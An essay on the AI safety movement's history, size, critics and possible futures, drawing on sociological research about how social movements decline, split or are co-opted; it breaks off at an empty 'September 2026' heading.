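# How the AI safety movement could decline, split or be absorbed into institutions

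## What the AI safety movement consists of

The AI safety movement is the network of researchers, nonprofits, donors, campaigners and officials who try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. They worry about people using AI to start a pandemic or cripple a power grid. Many also worry that AI systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. The movement began in the 2000s as a small group of people writing on web forums. By December 2026 it had members in the leading AI companies and several governments, and open opponents in the Trump administration. It may not last in that form, since other movements have faded, split into factions or been absorbed by the institutions they set out to change.

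### Who belongs, and who needs whom

The AI safety movement has no formal membership, and its boundaries are hard to define. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest rule for research, that a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A study of a biased hiring program would count. They point out that this rule conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations talk, and in practice most people use the term more narrowly, for work to prevent catastrophe. Researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and other present harms usually call their field AI ethics, and some of them are among the movement's sharpest critics.

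Roughly half of the movement does technical research, whose central problem is alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) defines alignment as keeping the objectives and behavior of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under worst-case conditions. These researchers work at universities, nonprofits and frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). The rest of the movement writes policy, staffs government institutes, runs campaigns or gives away money. Most of that money has come from donors close to effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning.

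These groups depend on one another for their present work. Donors fund research fellowships, which are like apprenticeships and last a few months. Organizers expected these programs to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Labs, nonprofits and government institutes recruit from them. Lab staff also act as mentors. Of the 2,328 safety papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, Google DeepMind employees are authors on 107, OpenAI employees on 74 and Anthropic employees on 51, often on projects that outsiders led.

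Campaigners need the researchers' authority and an audience, which they have mostly had to reach through others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026. One video that the group paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million.

### A short history

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the specialist organizations, was founded in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. An online community grew around them, which *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, traces to the early 2000s. Its members argued on forums about "existential risk", meaning threats to the survival or long-term future of humanity.

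Effective altruism brought money and recruits to the AI safety movement in the 2010s. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Many effective altruists came to see AI as both a great hope and a great danger, and went to work at the companies building it.

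AI safety gained academic respectability in the same decade. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as the landmark. The conference led to a research agenda and to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. OpenAI opened as a nonprofit that December, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016. By the time Anthropic was founded in 2021, large AI companies employed safety researchers. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried provided a burst of funding, which disappeared when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the same year.

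Governments began to get involved in 2023. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute, other countries copied it, and President Biden signed an executive order with transparency rules for AI developers. The news site Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits these gains to an "inside game" of expert advice and well-placed staff, but notes that some were easily reversed, as when President Trump rescinded the order. Public campaigning started at about the same time, with PauseAI and ControlAI both founded in 2023. In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, one of them outside Google DeepMind's London offices. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026, political committees that favor AI safety had become a major source of money in the US midterm elections.

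### How many people

The most detailed public count of people working on AI safety dates from September 2025. Its compiler listed about 70 organizations doing technical work and nearly 50 doing policy, governance or advocacy, then used each one's staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications to guess how many full-time jobs went to safety. The total was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them technical and 500 non-technical. The same person's count for 2022 was 400, with 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

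Some of the apparent near-tripling in three years comes from better searching. The 2025 list includes organizations that the earlier one missed, and the revised figure for technical researchers in 2016 is more than 100, compared with fewer than 50 in the old data.

The 2025 total is probably still too low. It counts jobs at organizations the compiler recognized as working on safety, so it misses professors who study safety in ordinary computer science departments, and it includes few Chinese groups. Other errors inflate the total, since one nonprofit appears twice and the list counts 25 safety jobs at a Cambridge institute, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of them belonged on the list. Readers who knew the field expected the omissions to outweigh the double counting.

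The omissions could be large, as the figures for the frontier labs show. The 2025 list counts 105 safety and governance jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a separate estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives her figure as roughly 373 people at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. xAI reportedly accounted for two or three of them. Replacing the 105 jobs with Olson's figure would raise the 2025 total to nearly 1,400, with the rest of the list unchanged. The substitution is rough, since Olson's count leaves "safety" undefined and may include people who moderate content or test products. Her count is the nearest thing to a 2026 headcount, but it covers only companies.

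Published papers suggest that the field is larger still. The three big machine-learning conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three still to come that year. Six hundred full-time researchers are unlikely to have written all of these, since much safety work never goes to a conference.

### Four things that rise and fall separately

"AI safety is growing" can mean at least four things. The movement is the people and organizations acting together to reduce catastrophic risk. The research field is an area of professional work, with conferences, jobs and techniques, and it can continue after the movement that started it has gone. The individual organizations each have their own staff, and one can grow or close while others do not. The concern about AI risk is held by members of the public and officials who may never have heard of the movement,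 the field or the organizations.

Two of these moved in opposite directions in 2024. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had done as much as anyone to start the field, closed, while the number of safety papers at the big conferences rose from 101 to 370. At about the same time, MIRI gave up most of its technical research and turned to advocacy.

The field may be outgrowing the movement too. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a traceable link to a safety organization or to one of the movement's funders. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Nine papers are a poor baseline, and the search missed some links. Even so, most of the people now publishing on safety have no visible tie to the movement and may not share its fears. For example, a paper on stopping chatbots from giving offensive answers can count as safety research even if its author has never thought about human extinction.

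Public concern about AI also exists independently of the movement. In September 2026 senior US defense officials attacked effective altruism by name, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since that campaign began. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. People with that concern can also turn to organizations outside the movement. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) carries the logos of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI beside those of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. If the three safety groups disappeared, the teachers and actors would still have their own reasons to want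 limits on AI.

### An "epistemic community" and its critics

Scholars who study the movement often call it an epistemic community, a term from political science. Belfield gives the usual definition: a network of experts who have recognized competence in some domain and a claim to knowledge that policymakers need, and who share principles, beliefs about causes, standards of proof and a policy project. The scientists and strategists behind the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses are a standard example. Belfield applied the idea to AI researchers in general, including those campaigning against autonomous weapons.

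Ahmed and colleagues apply it to AI safety. They argue that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority), have merged into one community whose recruiting and research sustain each other. They look at four places where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They illustrate it with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, chooses a career on the community's advice and ends up building language models at a company, while reading safety papers on the community's forums in the evening. Such a community is hard to end by closing an institute or cutting off a donor, because its members are spread across companies, universities and policy organizations. The FTX bankruptcy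 was a fair test of this, and Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" afterwards.

The movement could lose its influence more easily than it could disappear. Belfield, drawing on earlier research, lists the conditions that help expert communities like this one persuade governments. The issue should be uncertain and prominent, and the experts should have access to decision-makers, goals that fit existing institutions, and more unity than their rivals. They also do best early, while officials still treat the issue as technical. Belfield expected in 2020 that the subject would become less novel and more political, and that the opportunity for influence might shrink. The subject has since become more political in the United States.

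Shazeda Ahmed, a critic of the AI safety community, complains in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that work toward or about human-level AI receives far more money than work on everyday harms. Ahmed adds that philanthropic grants place journalists sympathetic to AI safety in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI come from the safety field. As a result, Ahmed argues, an outsider could mistake a niche view for a consensus. High public concern about AI does not rebut this point, because it is not evidence that experts agree.

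In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Part of this contrast comes from the sorting method. Each paper could go into only one category, and Silva's definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost automatically be classed as ethics. Silva would reply that the definitions follow institutional usage, and that the decision to call racial harm "bias" and a bioweapon "safety" is what is in dispute. Members of the movement tend to answer by pointing to the scale of the harms they want to prevent. Silva quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute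 as saying that once everyone is extinct, the other issues cease to matter.

Silva also repeats an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's ideas descend from eugenics through transhumanism and related philosophies. The origins of a community's ideas can explain why it neglects certain harms, but they don't show whether AI might escape human control. The fear that it might is also older than the movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* finds it in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

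Another complaint is about standards of proof. It should trouble members most because the people making it take their fears seriously. The community built its own intellectual world outside the universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes, and may have lost some of academia's strengths. Navaie checked ten alignment papers for independent replication, outside audits or external tests of the main claim and found none, though nine of the papers discussed their limitations properly. With only ten papers and one coder, this is a pilot study, but if independent checking were routine, at least one of the papers should have shown it.

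### What would count as decline, a split or absorption

Decline means a fall in the movement's capacity to act that lasts two years or more. The signs would be fewer people working against catastrophic risk outside the companies and agencies they want to change, less money for them, and fewer of their demands reaching legislators and executives. At least two of these signs should appear together. The movement could be in decline even if more safety papers were being published and the public was frightened. A single defeat would not be enough to show decline. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the movement's allies were spending heavily on elections the following year.

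The movement has split when groups that used to share donors, staff or campaigns stop sharing them and work for opposite results, for example by lobbying on opposite sides of the same bill. Campaigners who distrust Anthropic's safety researchers but want the same law are still part of the same movement.

Absorption is the hardest outcome to establish, because when a company hires safety researchers, outsiders cannot tell which is changing the other. The movement has been absorbed only if its people, money or research agenda have moved inside an institution and the institution has made no significant concession in return, such as delaying a product, losing a contract or accepting a law it did not want. If the institution did make such a concession because of the movement, "influence" is the better word.

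Insiders' public statements are weaker evidence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in 2026 that about 1,337 employees of the major Western labs had asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Employees fully absorbed into their labs would have little reason to sign such a request. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also issuing loud warnings that September, so signing may have carried little risk. A petition opposing their employer's position would be a better test.

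## What sociologists know about how movements end

Sociologists have studied how movements begin far more closely than how they end. In 2004 Ruud Koopmans, a scholar of European protest, called the explanation of decline "perhaps the weakest chain in social movement theory and research". The political scientist Christian Davenport repeats this judgment in *Killing Social Movements from the Outside or the Inside* (2014). Part of the problem is that scholars write of decline, decay, disbanding, mortality and demobilization, often without making clear whether they mean the same thing. Movements also seldom end on a particular day. Oliver notes in *Overview of Concepts/Theory in Social Movements* (2003) that their activity rises and falls, and that organizations and attitudes remain after it subsides.

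### The stage model and the five endings

The standard textbook account goes back to Herbert Blumer, a Chicago sociologist of the mid-twentieth century. Christiansen (2024), in *Four Stages of Social Movements*, gives the modern names of Blumer's stages as emergence, coalescence, bureaucratization and decline. During emergence, many people are unhappy about something, but they complain separately. During coalescence, they find one another, agree on who is to blame and start to march behind recognizable leaders. During bureaucratization, paid specialists take over much of the work from volunteers, and the movement's organizations get regular access to officials.

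Decline can take five forms, and only some of them are defeats. A movement can succeed, as the campaign for women's suffrage did. Its organizations can fail, usually because they split into factions or because a core of activists becomes so absorbed in the cause that newcomers can't get in. Christiansen cites Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a large American student group of the 1960s, as an example of both problems. Authorities can co-opt the movement's leaders, who come to identify with the institution they were fighting. Authorities can also repress the movement with spies and jail. Finally, a movement can become established in the mainstream. American authorities once brutally repressed the labor movement, but most American workers now have a legal right to bargain collectively.

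The model describes the move to paid staff well. Volunteers get tired, and Christiansen observes that many movements fade because members struggle to stay excited. An organization with paid staff can keep working even when enthusiasm is low.

The model is a weak forecasting tool because it gives no timetable and does not specify the conditions that make one ending likelier than another. Movements also skip stages or go backward, and SDS itself reappeared in the 2000s. Because the possible endings include victory, defeat and respectability, it is hard to imagine a movement whose history would count against the model. *Theory and Research in Social Movements* (Morris and Herring, 1984) also reveals a problem of definition. Scholars in Blumer's tradition defined movements as action outside established institutions, so they stopped studying a movement as a movement once it had become institutional.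 To that extent, "decline" reflects a change in what the scholars counted as a movement. The sociologist Charles Tilly rejected the premise that a movement is a group that is born and develops. He instead studied a continuing series of exchanges between people in power and people who claim to speak for those without it.

The AI safety movement has gone through the stages out of order. It had research institutes, salaried staff and sympathetic officials before it had much of a popular wing. PauseAI and ControlAI came more than two decades after MIRI. The movement has since gained street campaigners and election money, whereas an observer using the model in 2020 would have placed it in the bureaucratic stage and expected decline next.

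### Gamson's 53 challenging groups

William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) is the best-known attempt to count the outcomes of movements. Gamson took a random sample of "challenging groups", meaning groups that try to mobilize people who are not yet organized, against a target outside their own ranks. Most studies instead start from a movement that somebody has already found interesting. The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* describes the sample as 53 organizations, drawn from hundreds that existed in the United States between 1800 and 1945. *Three Perspectives on Three Books* (Williams, Gamson and Tilly, 1981) explains that Gamson used historians' accounts wherever possible and original documents only as a last resort.

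Gamson asked whether each group won acceptance and whether it won new advantages. A group won acceptance if its antagonist came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests. It won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained benefits during the challenge or its aftermath. Combining the two yes-or-no answers gives four outcomes.

| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
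| **Accepted** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Not accepted** | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Of the 53 groups, 31 (58%) won recognition, results or both, and four-fifths won either both or neither. *What Works?* (Fuller 2005) counts 49% of the groups as successful, meaning that they achieved most or all of the new advantages they sought.

"Co-optation" has a narrower meaning in Gamson's table than in the stage model. It depends on what the institution conceded, regardless of whether a leader's views changed, so it is easier to check from the outside. If a group's leader dines with ministers and the group wins a good law, the outcome is a full response, however close the leader and the ministers become.

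Gamson hardly used the four categories afterward. His analysis mostly treats acceptance and new advantages separately and looks for traits that go with each, as Giugni (1994) complains in *The outcomes of social movements*. Groups did better when they had a single demand rather than several, when they were centralized, bureaucratic and free of factions, and when they offered members a reward that outsiders could not share.

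Critics questioned both Gamson's coding and his statistics. They objected that his indicators of success did not separate what a group had won from what people at the time believed it had won. They also pointed out that a protest does not necessarily cause the gains that follow it. A large share of the 53 groups were trade unions, and one union's success may have depended on another's, so the sample may contain fewer than 53 independent tests. Gamson's tables compared one trait with one outcome and could not show which traits mattered once the others were held constant.

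Gamson printed his full data in the book, which allowed several other sociologists to reanalyze it. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, found that groups threatening to replace or destroy established groups usually failed, and that groups with many strong alliances did better than groups fighting alone. John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross found that bureaucracy and central leadership helped a group win acceptance but not new advantages. The textbook chapter suggests that they help with acceptance because a target finds it easier to talk to an organization with an identifiable leader. If the same pattern holds for AI safety, the movement's well-staffed institutes will be better at getting meetings than concessions.

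Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis did the most damage to Gamson's findings. It found that a group's organization and tactics had no effect on whether it succeeded, and argued that broad national crises explained success better. Gamson replied that Goldstone had concentrated on technique and neglected the theory and the historical cases. In 1992 a team led by R. Scott Frey repeated the analysis with Gamson's coding, Goldstone's changes and the team's own changes. The team still found that groups did worse if they wanted to displace their opponents or if they had factions. The result on displacement is therefore better supported than the results on bureaucracy or tactics, though all of these studies use the same 53 groups.

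### How outside pressure works inside a group

Gamson's data record each group's traits and its outcome, but little about what happened in between. Davenport's *How Social Movements Die* examines some of that process. Earlier explanations of why groups die tended to blame either internal trouble, such as factions, or external trouble, such as police repression. Davenport argues that each makes the other worse.

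Davenport argues, roughly, that leaders of a group challenging the authorities predict what the authorities will do to them, and recruit, train and reassure members accordingly. The authorities meanwhile try to spoil those preparations. If the leaders have predicted correctly, an arrest or a raid does limited harm, because members expected it and know what to do. If the authorities use much more force than anyone expected, or an unforeseen tactic, the preparations look foolish. The leaders must then work out a new response, which Davenport calls reappraisal. When they can't, members lose confidence in them and the group breaks up from within. Informants make this more likely, because the authorities can learn from them what the group expects and do something else.

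Davenport's case is the Republic of New Africa, a black nationalist organization founded in Detroit in 1968 that wanted an independent country in the American South. He had previously unavailable records covering both the group and the city, state and federal authorities working against it. According to Demirel-Pegg's summary in *The Demobilization of Protest Campaigns*, the group demobilized when its leaders could no longer reappraise and respond effectively and trust within it eroded. This is a single, unusual case, and it probably overstates how often repression plays a part in demobilization, because groups with extensive police files are likely to be ones the police pressed hard.

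Davenport also gives the most usable definition of demobilization. It has four signs: the formal organization closes or changes greatly, members leave (especially founders and regulars), the group acts much less, or its ideas shift fundamentally from the original claim. Any one of these is enough, but several usually appear together. A movement can show any of them without having failed. Demirel-Pegg's example is the Baltic and Crimean Tatar protests of 1987 and 1988. The Soviet authorities shut them down, but by then they had set off other protests that ended with the fall of the Soviet Union.

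Davenport's mechanism requires only a surprise and a reason for distrust, so it could affect the AI safety movement even though nobody has raided an AI safety organization and the attacks by US defense officials in September 2026 were verbal. The movement is open to surprise because it relies heavily on predictions about how companies and governments will behave. It survived the collapse of FTX, which surprised nearly everyone in it. A shock would be a harder test if it made campaigners believe that their friends inside a lab had known about it and kept quiet.

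### Organizations that change and movements that wait

Many organizations outlive the purpose or the excitement that created them. The classic account of what happens next combines the ideas of Max Weber and Robert Michels. Weber thought that a movement built around a charismatic leader must settle into routine if it is to last, and Michels studied how the officials of socialist parties came to run them. On this view, an organization that acquires offices and salaries grows cautious. Its leaders start to care most about keeping it going, and they replace its original aims with more acceptable ones.

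In 1966 the sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that this is only one of several paths. Movement organizations also merge, form coalitions, split, vanish or become more radical. The outcome depends on observable conditions, including whether public feeling for the cause is rising or falling and why members stay. People who joined for a salary or for companionship will tolerate a change of aims that believers would not. A small organization that demands a lot of its members is better protected from outside pressure than one that lets anyone join and asks little. Zald and Ash also described "becalmed" organizations, which have a secure niche and loyal supporters but have not achieved their goals and have stopped growing.

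MIRI is a good counterexample to the Weber and Michels account, in which organizations grow more cautious as they age. After more than two decades, it turned to campaigning for a halt to the development of more powerful AI systems. The March of Dimes began in the 1930s to fight polio and turned to birth defects and infant mortality after the vaccine arrived. That change of aims was hardly a betrayal, because goal displacement is a real danger only when the original problem remains.

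In 1989, Verta Taylor added another possibility, which she called abeyance. A movement in abeyance stops trying to reach the masses and concentrates on preserving its people, identity and ideas. Taylor studied the American women's movement, which historians had tended to treat as dead between the winning of the vote in 1920 and the revival of the 1960s. She found that after 1945 a small group of committed feminists, many of them in the National Woman's Party, had kept going through a hostile period. The core that sustains a movement in abeyance is typically long-serving, centralized and hard to join, with a strong culture of its own. When conditions improve, younger activists inherit its contacts and goals.

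AI safety seems well equipped for abeyance. Its online forums are cheap to run, its members are unusually committed, and it was small and obscure for its first decade. A ten-year fall in staff, money and influence would be decline, but the movement could recover from it. But Christiansen blames the failure of SDS on members who resembled one another, held rigid views and put off newcomers, and similar qualities would help a core group survive such a decade. Taylor's feminists had the same problem, and recruited few young women while they waited.

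### A movement with money and friends in the industry

Most of this research concerns people with little power. Amenta (2010) defines political movements as efforts to alter "power deficits" by mobilizing regular citizens for sustained political action. Tilly's definition requires a constituency that lacks formal representation. Workers, black Americans and students fit these definitions easily, but the AI safety network fits them badly because it has billionaire donors, published experts and employees inside the companies it worries about. Only its campaigning wing tries to mobilize regular citizens.

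The mismatch is smaller than it looks. Oliver also prefers to study movements of people without power, but refuses to rule out elites and cites the campaign against child abuse, which was largely a movement of social workers. Goldstone (2004) argued that politically active groups in democracies often use protest alongside ordinary politics, so protesting doesn't prove that a group is a political outsider. Andrews and Edwards (2004), in *Advocacy Organizations in the U.S. Political Process*, aimed to connect separate research on movements, interest groups and nonprofits, because all three fields were studying organizations that try to influence policy. A Washington nonprofit that drafts AI bills is an advocacy organization in this sense, even if nobody protests in support of it.

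Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward studied movements of the poor and concluded that building organizations weakens them, because poor people's only real power is to disrupt institutions that need their cooperation. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) treats this as the fundamental challenge to Gamson, who had found that organized groups did better. AI safety has money and access, so organization probably weakens it less. But some of its members do work that the labs need and, like the strikers Piven and Cloward studied, could stop doing it.

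A theory from the sociology of science fits AI safety more closely. In 2005 Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a general theory of "scientific and intellectual movements", which they defined as collective efforts to pursue a research program against resistance from other scholars. They argued that such a movement is more likely to arise when people of high standing are unhappy with the dominant ideas in their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to jobs, money and prestige, has places where members meet potential recruits over a long period, and can describe its ideas in terms that matter to others in the field.

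AI safety meets the conditions for success fairly well. It has had wealthy donors and, increasingly, paid positions in industry. Members and recruits spend months together in its fellowships and campus groups. It has also learned to present alignment as a way to make products reliable, which ordinary engineers care about. The condition for emergence, support from people of high standing, fits less well. The movement began among amateurs on web forums, and prominent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave it their full public support only in 2023. Such support may have mattered more for the movement's growth than for its start.

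Frickel and Gross regard all these movements as temporary, because they either fail and disappear or succeed and become an accepted specialty or school of thought. By that standard, AI safety research is well on its way to succeeding, since most people now publishing on it have no visible tie to the movement. But the theory concerns resistance from other scholars, and a specialty can be secure while nobody acts on its warnings. A company doesn't have to delay a model because a journal accepts alignment papers. Oliver notes that movements of ideas are often linked to other kinds of movement. AI safety is a clear case, since its intellectual movement has largely won acceptance but the political movement tied to it has not.

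### Do most movements fail?

People inside and outside the AI safety movement sometimes argue that it will probably fail because most social movements do. This argument takes the "outside view", which means estimating how likely something is from a class of similar cases before looking at its details. That is a sensible habit, but the estimate depends on which cases are counted as similar.

The claim does not follow from Gamson's sample, which is the closest to a random one. Of its 53 groups, 42% won nothing and 49% won most or all of the gains they sought. If the groups were independent draws, the margin of error around the 49% would run from about 36% to 62%. The range should be wider because many of the groups were unions and therefore not fully independent, so the data allow no estimate more precise than "about half."

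Gamson's figure may also overstate how often movements succeed, because his sample could only include groups that left a trace in the historical record, and those that met a few times and gave up are missing. The success rate is much lower if the count starts from grievances. *Movement Emergence and Success* reports on communities that researchers chose because someone had proposed a risky project there, whether or not anyone had protested. They found little contention, and in almost a third of the cases the community came to welcome the project as a source of jobs. If every unorganized grievance counts as a failed movement, then nearly all movements fail. AI safety already has more than a hundred organizations and has survived the loss of a major donor, so its chances should be compared with those of movements that got at least as far, not with those of unorganized grievances.

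Gamson counted organizations rather than whole movements. The 42% figure might be a fair first guess for a new campaign group in Washington, but a movement with a hundred organizations can lose forty and still win the law it wants. A movement can also influence policy without winning its main demand. The Townsend Movement of the 1930s wanted $200 a month for every American aged sixty or over and never got it, yet the textbook chapter credits it with influencing the Social Security Act of 1935. The movement's leaders and the pensioners might disagree about whether it failed.

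A group's goals are a better guide to its chances than the average success rate. Groups that try to displace their opponents tend to lose, the finding that survived the reanalyses, and the AI safety movement includes both groups that seek to do this and groups that don't. A law requiring frontier labs to publish their safety plans would leave them in business. A ban on superintelligence would forbid what several of them exist to build, so their owners would probably fight it harder. A transparency campaign might therefore have roughly even odds, while the estimate for a ban should start well below that.

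None of these figures measures how often movements prevent catastrophes. Gamson would have counted a disclosure law as a new advantage, and so at least a partial success, even if the companies obeyed it and still lost control of an AI system.

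## Loss of public attention and organized opposition

Politicians act on AI risk when they think voters care about it or when experts they trust insist that they act. The movement can lose influence just because the public's attention moves to something else. Politicians paid little attention to AI risk in 2025, and public attention surged in September 2026. The surge also drew well-funded opponents with allies in the White House.

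### The issue-attention cycle

Anthony Downs described the usual course of public attention in a 1972 article about ecology. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) treats his account as a general claim about American domestic issues and lists five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, experts and advocates worry about a problem that the public ignores. The public then discovers the problem through a crisis and responds with alarm and euphoric enthusiasm for solving it. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost, and their support weakens. Interest gradually declines in the fourth. Even if nobody has solved the problem, the issue then enters a post-problem stage, which Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest" (quoted in Cahn).

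AI safety is most vulnerable in the third stage, because some of its demands would cost much more than others. Few voters would notice the cost of a law that makes labs publish safety plans, but a slowdown could lower growth, and its opponents would tell voters that it let China take the lead in AI.

The cycle isn't inevitable. Critics have objected that Downs neglected two things that can sustain attention: links to other issues, and new institutions that keep working after the excitement ends. Peters and Hogwood's test partly supports the second objection, since it found that organizational activity on an issue peaks during the height of public concern or just afterward. If a brief panic leads to a new agency or reporting rule, the movement may still have it years after public attention fades.

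### Dates that pass and members who tire

Warnings that include a date can also lose their urgency if the date passes without the predicted event. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned on Fox News in September 2026 that self-improving AI could become capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade. Hashim and Irwin report that Anthropic's Jack Clark thought full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds more capable AI without human help, was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. If nothing happens in those years, the people who believed the warnings will have to decide what to do.

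For decades, the standard account of how a group responds when its prediction fails came from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who expected a flood on December 21, 1954, and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, the group had done little recruiting before then. When neither the flood nor the saucers came, its members supposedly believed more firmly and began to seek converts. The case became a founding example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

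Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that most of this is false. Martin's followers had sent out press releases, published in magazines and planned a book before the date of the predicted flood. Afterward Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The researchers also influenced what they observed. The group revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's attempt to explain the failure, then came back into the house and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the now much-quoted message that the group's goodness had called off the flood.

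Later research mostly points the same way. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group that did not turn to recruiting after its predicted date passed, and of a Baha'i group that lost members and conviction. Melton's *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* presents the best-known contrary view, that failed predictions tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that scholars find surviving groups more easily than dead ones. Of the five groups that Melton said survived, two fell apart at once, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify the fate of a fourth.

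Kelly calls such failures "often fatal", which overstates the evidence, at least for large organizations. The Jehovah's Witnesses have predicted the end of the world several times and still exist, though two studies found that the failed predictions hurt their recruiting. Weaker recruiting is also the likelier danger for AI safety. Its forecasts are usually probabilities, and someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years expects to be alive when the ten years are over. The movement's core would therefore probably survive if 2030 passed without a catastrophe. But newspapers and voters tend to remember the date in a forecast without the probability attached to it.

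Exhaustion works more slowly. People who think they have three years left may put off savings, children or a career, but they can't do so indefinitely. Charles Laughead, a physician in Martin's group, lost his university job over the prophecy. On the night it failed, he said that he had "cut every bridge" and couldn't let himself doubt. Such sacrifices can keep people committed for a while, but the group did not stay together for long. Most people in the AI safety movement are paid for their work, which makes it easier to keep going through a year when little happens, but its volunteer campaigners have less to fall back on.

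### The weak year of 2025

After Vice President JD Vance rejected "safety" as the theme of the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht explained in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* why safety advocates' methods from 2023 no longer worked. In 2023 politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and were glad to have experts explain it. Safety advocates did so and warned them of the dangers. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met several of these advocates and later founded the first government safety institute and hosted the first summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI. They could also look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, so few advocates still seemed neutral.

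Leicht then considered the other ways to influence politicians and found that the movement had none of them. Voters told pollsters they supported safety rules but did not list AI safety among the issues that mattered most to them. Republicans associated it with Biden, and Democrats hardly defended it. Safety rules also couldn't pass quietly as a bipartisan technical matter, because that works only for cheap policies.

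The setbacks of that year fit this account. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and host governments dropped "safety" from the name of the summits. Britain, which had started the series, still had no law on frontier AI in October 2026. Trump also wanted to bar American states for a decade from regulating AI. Congress refused, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts, and in December 2025 Trump tried to get the same result by executive order. Congress's refusal means that the movement and its allies of convenience could still block a hostile law in their worst year.

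Public opinion gave the AI safety movement little help. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. About 300 people attended what the post calls the world's largest AI safety protest. By comparison, a petition against one data center in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

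Even so, the movement's setback in 2025 was not a decline, because it caused no lasting loss of capacity. The number of people working on AI safety had risen since 2022, and the big conferences accepted more safety papers than ever. The movement lost access to governments but kept its staff and money, so it was ready when attention returned.

Leicht's diagnosis has held up better than some of the advice. Leicht warned the movement against joining environmentalists in opposing data centers, arguing that such alliances would burden it with other people's unpopular causes. Within a year, opposition to data centers was one of the most popular causes in American politics.

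### September 2026

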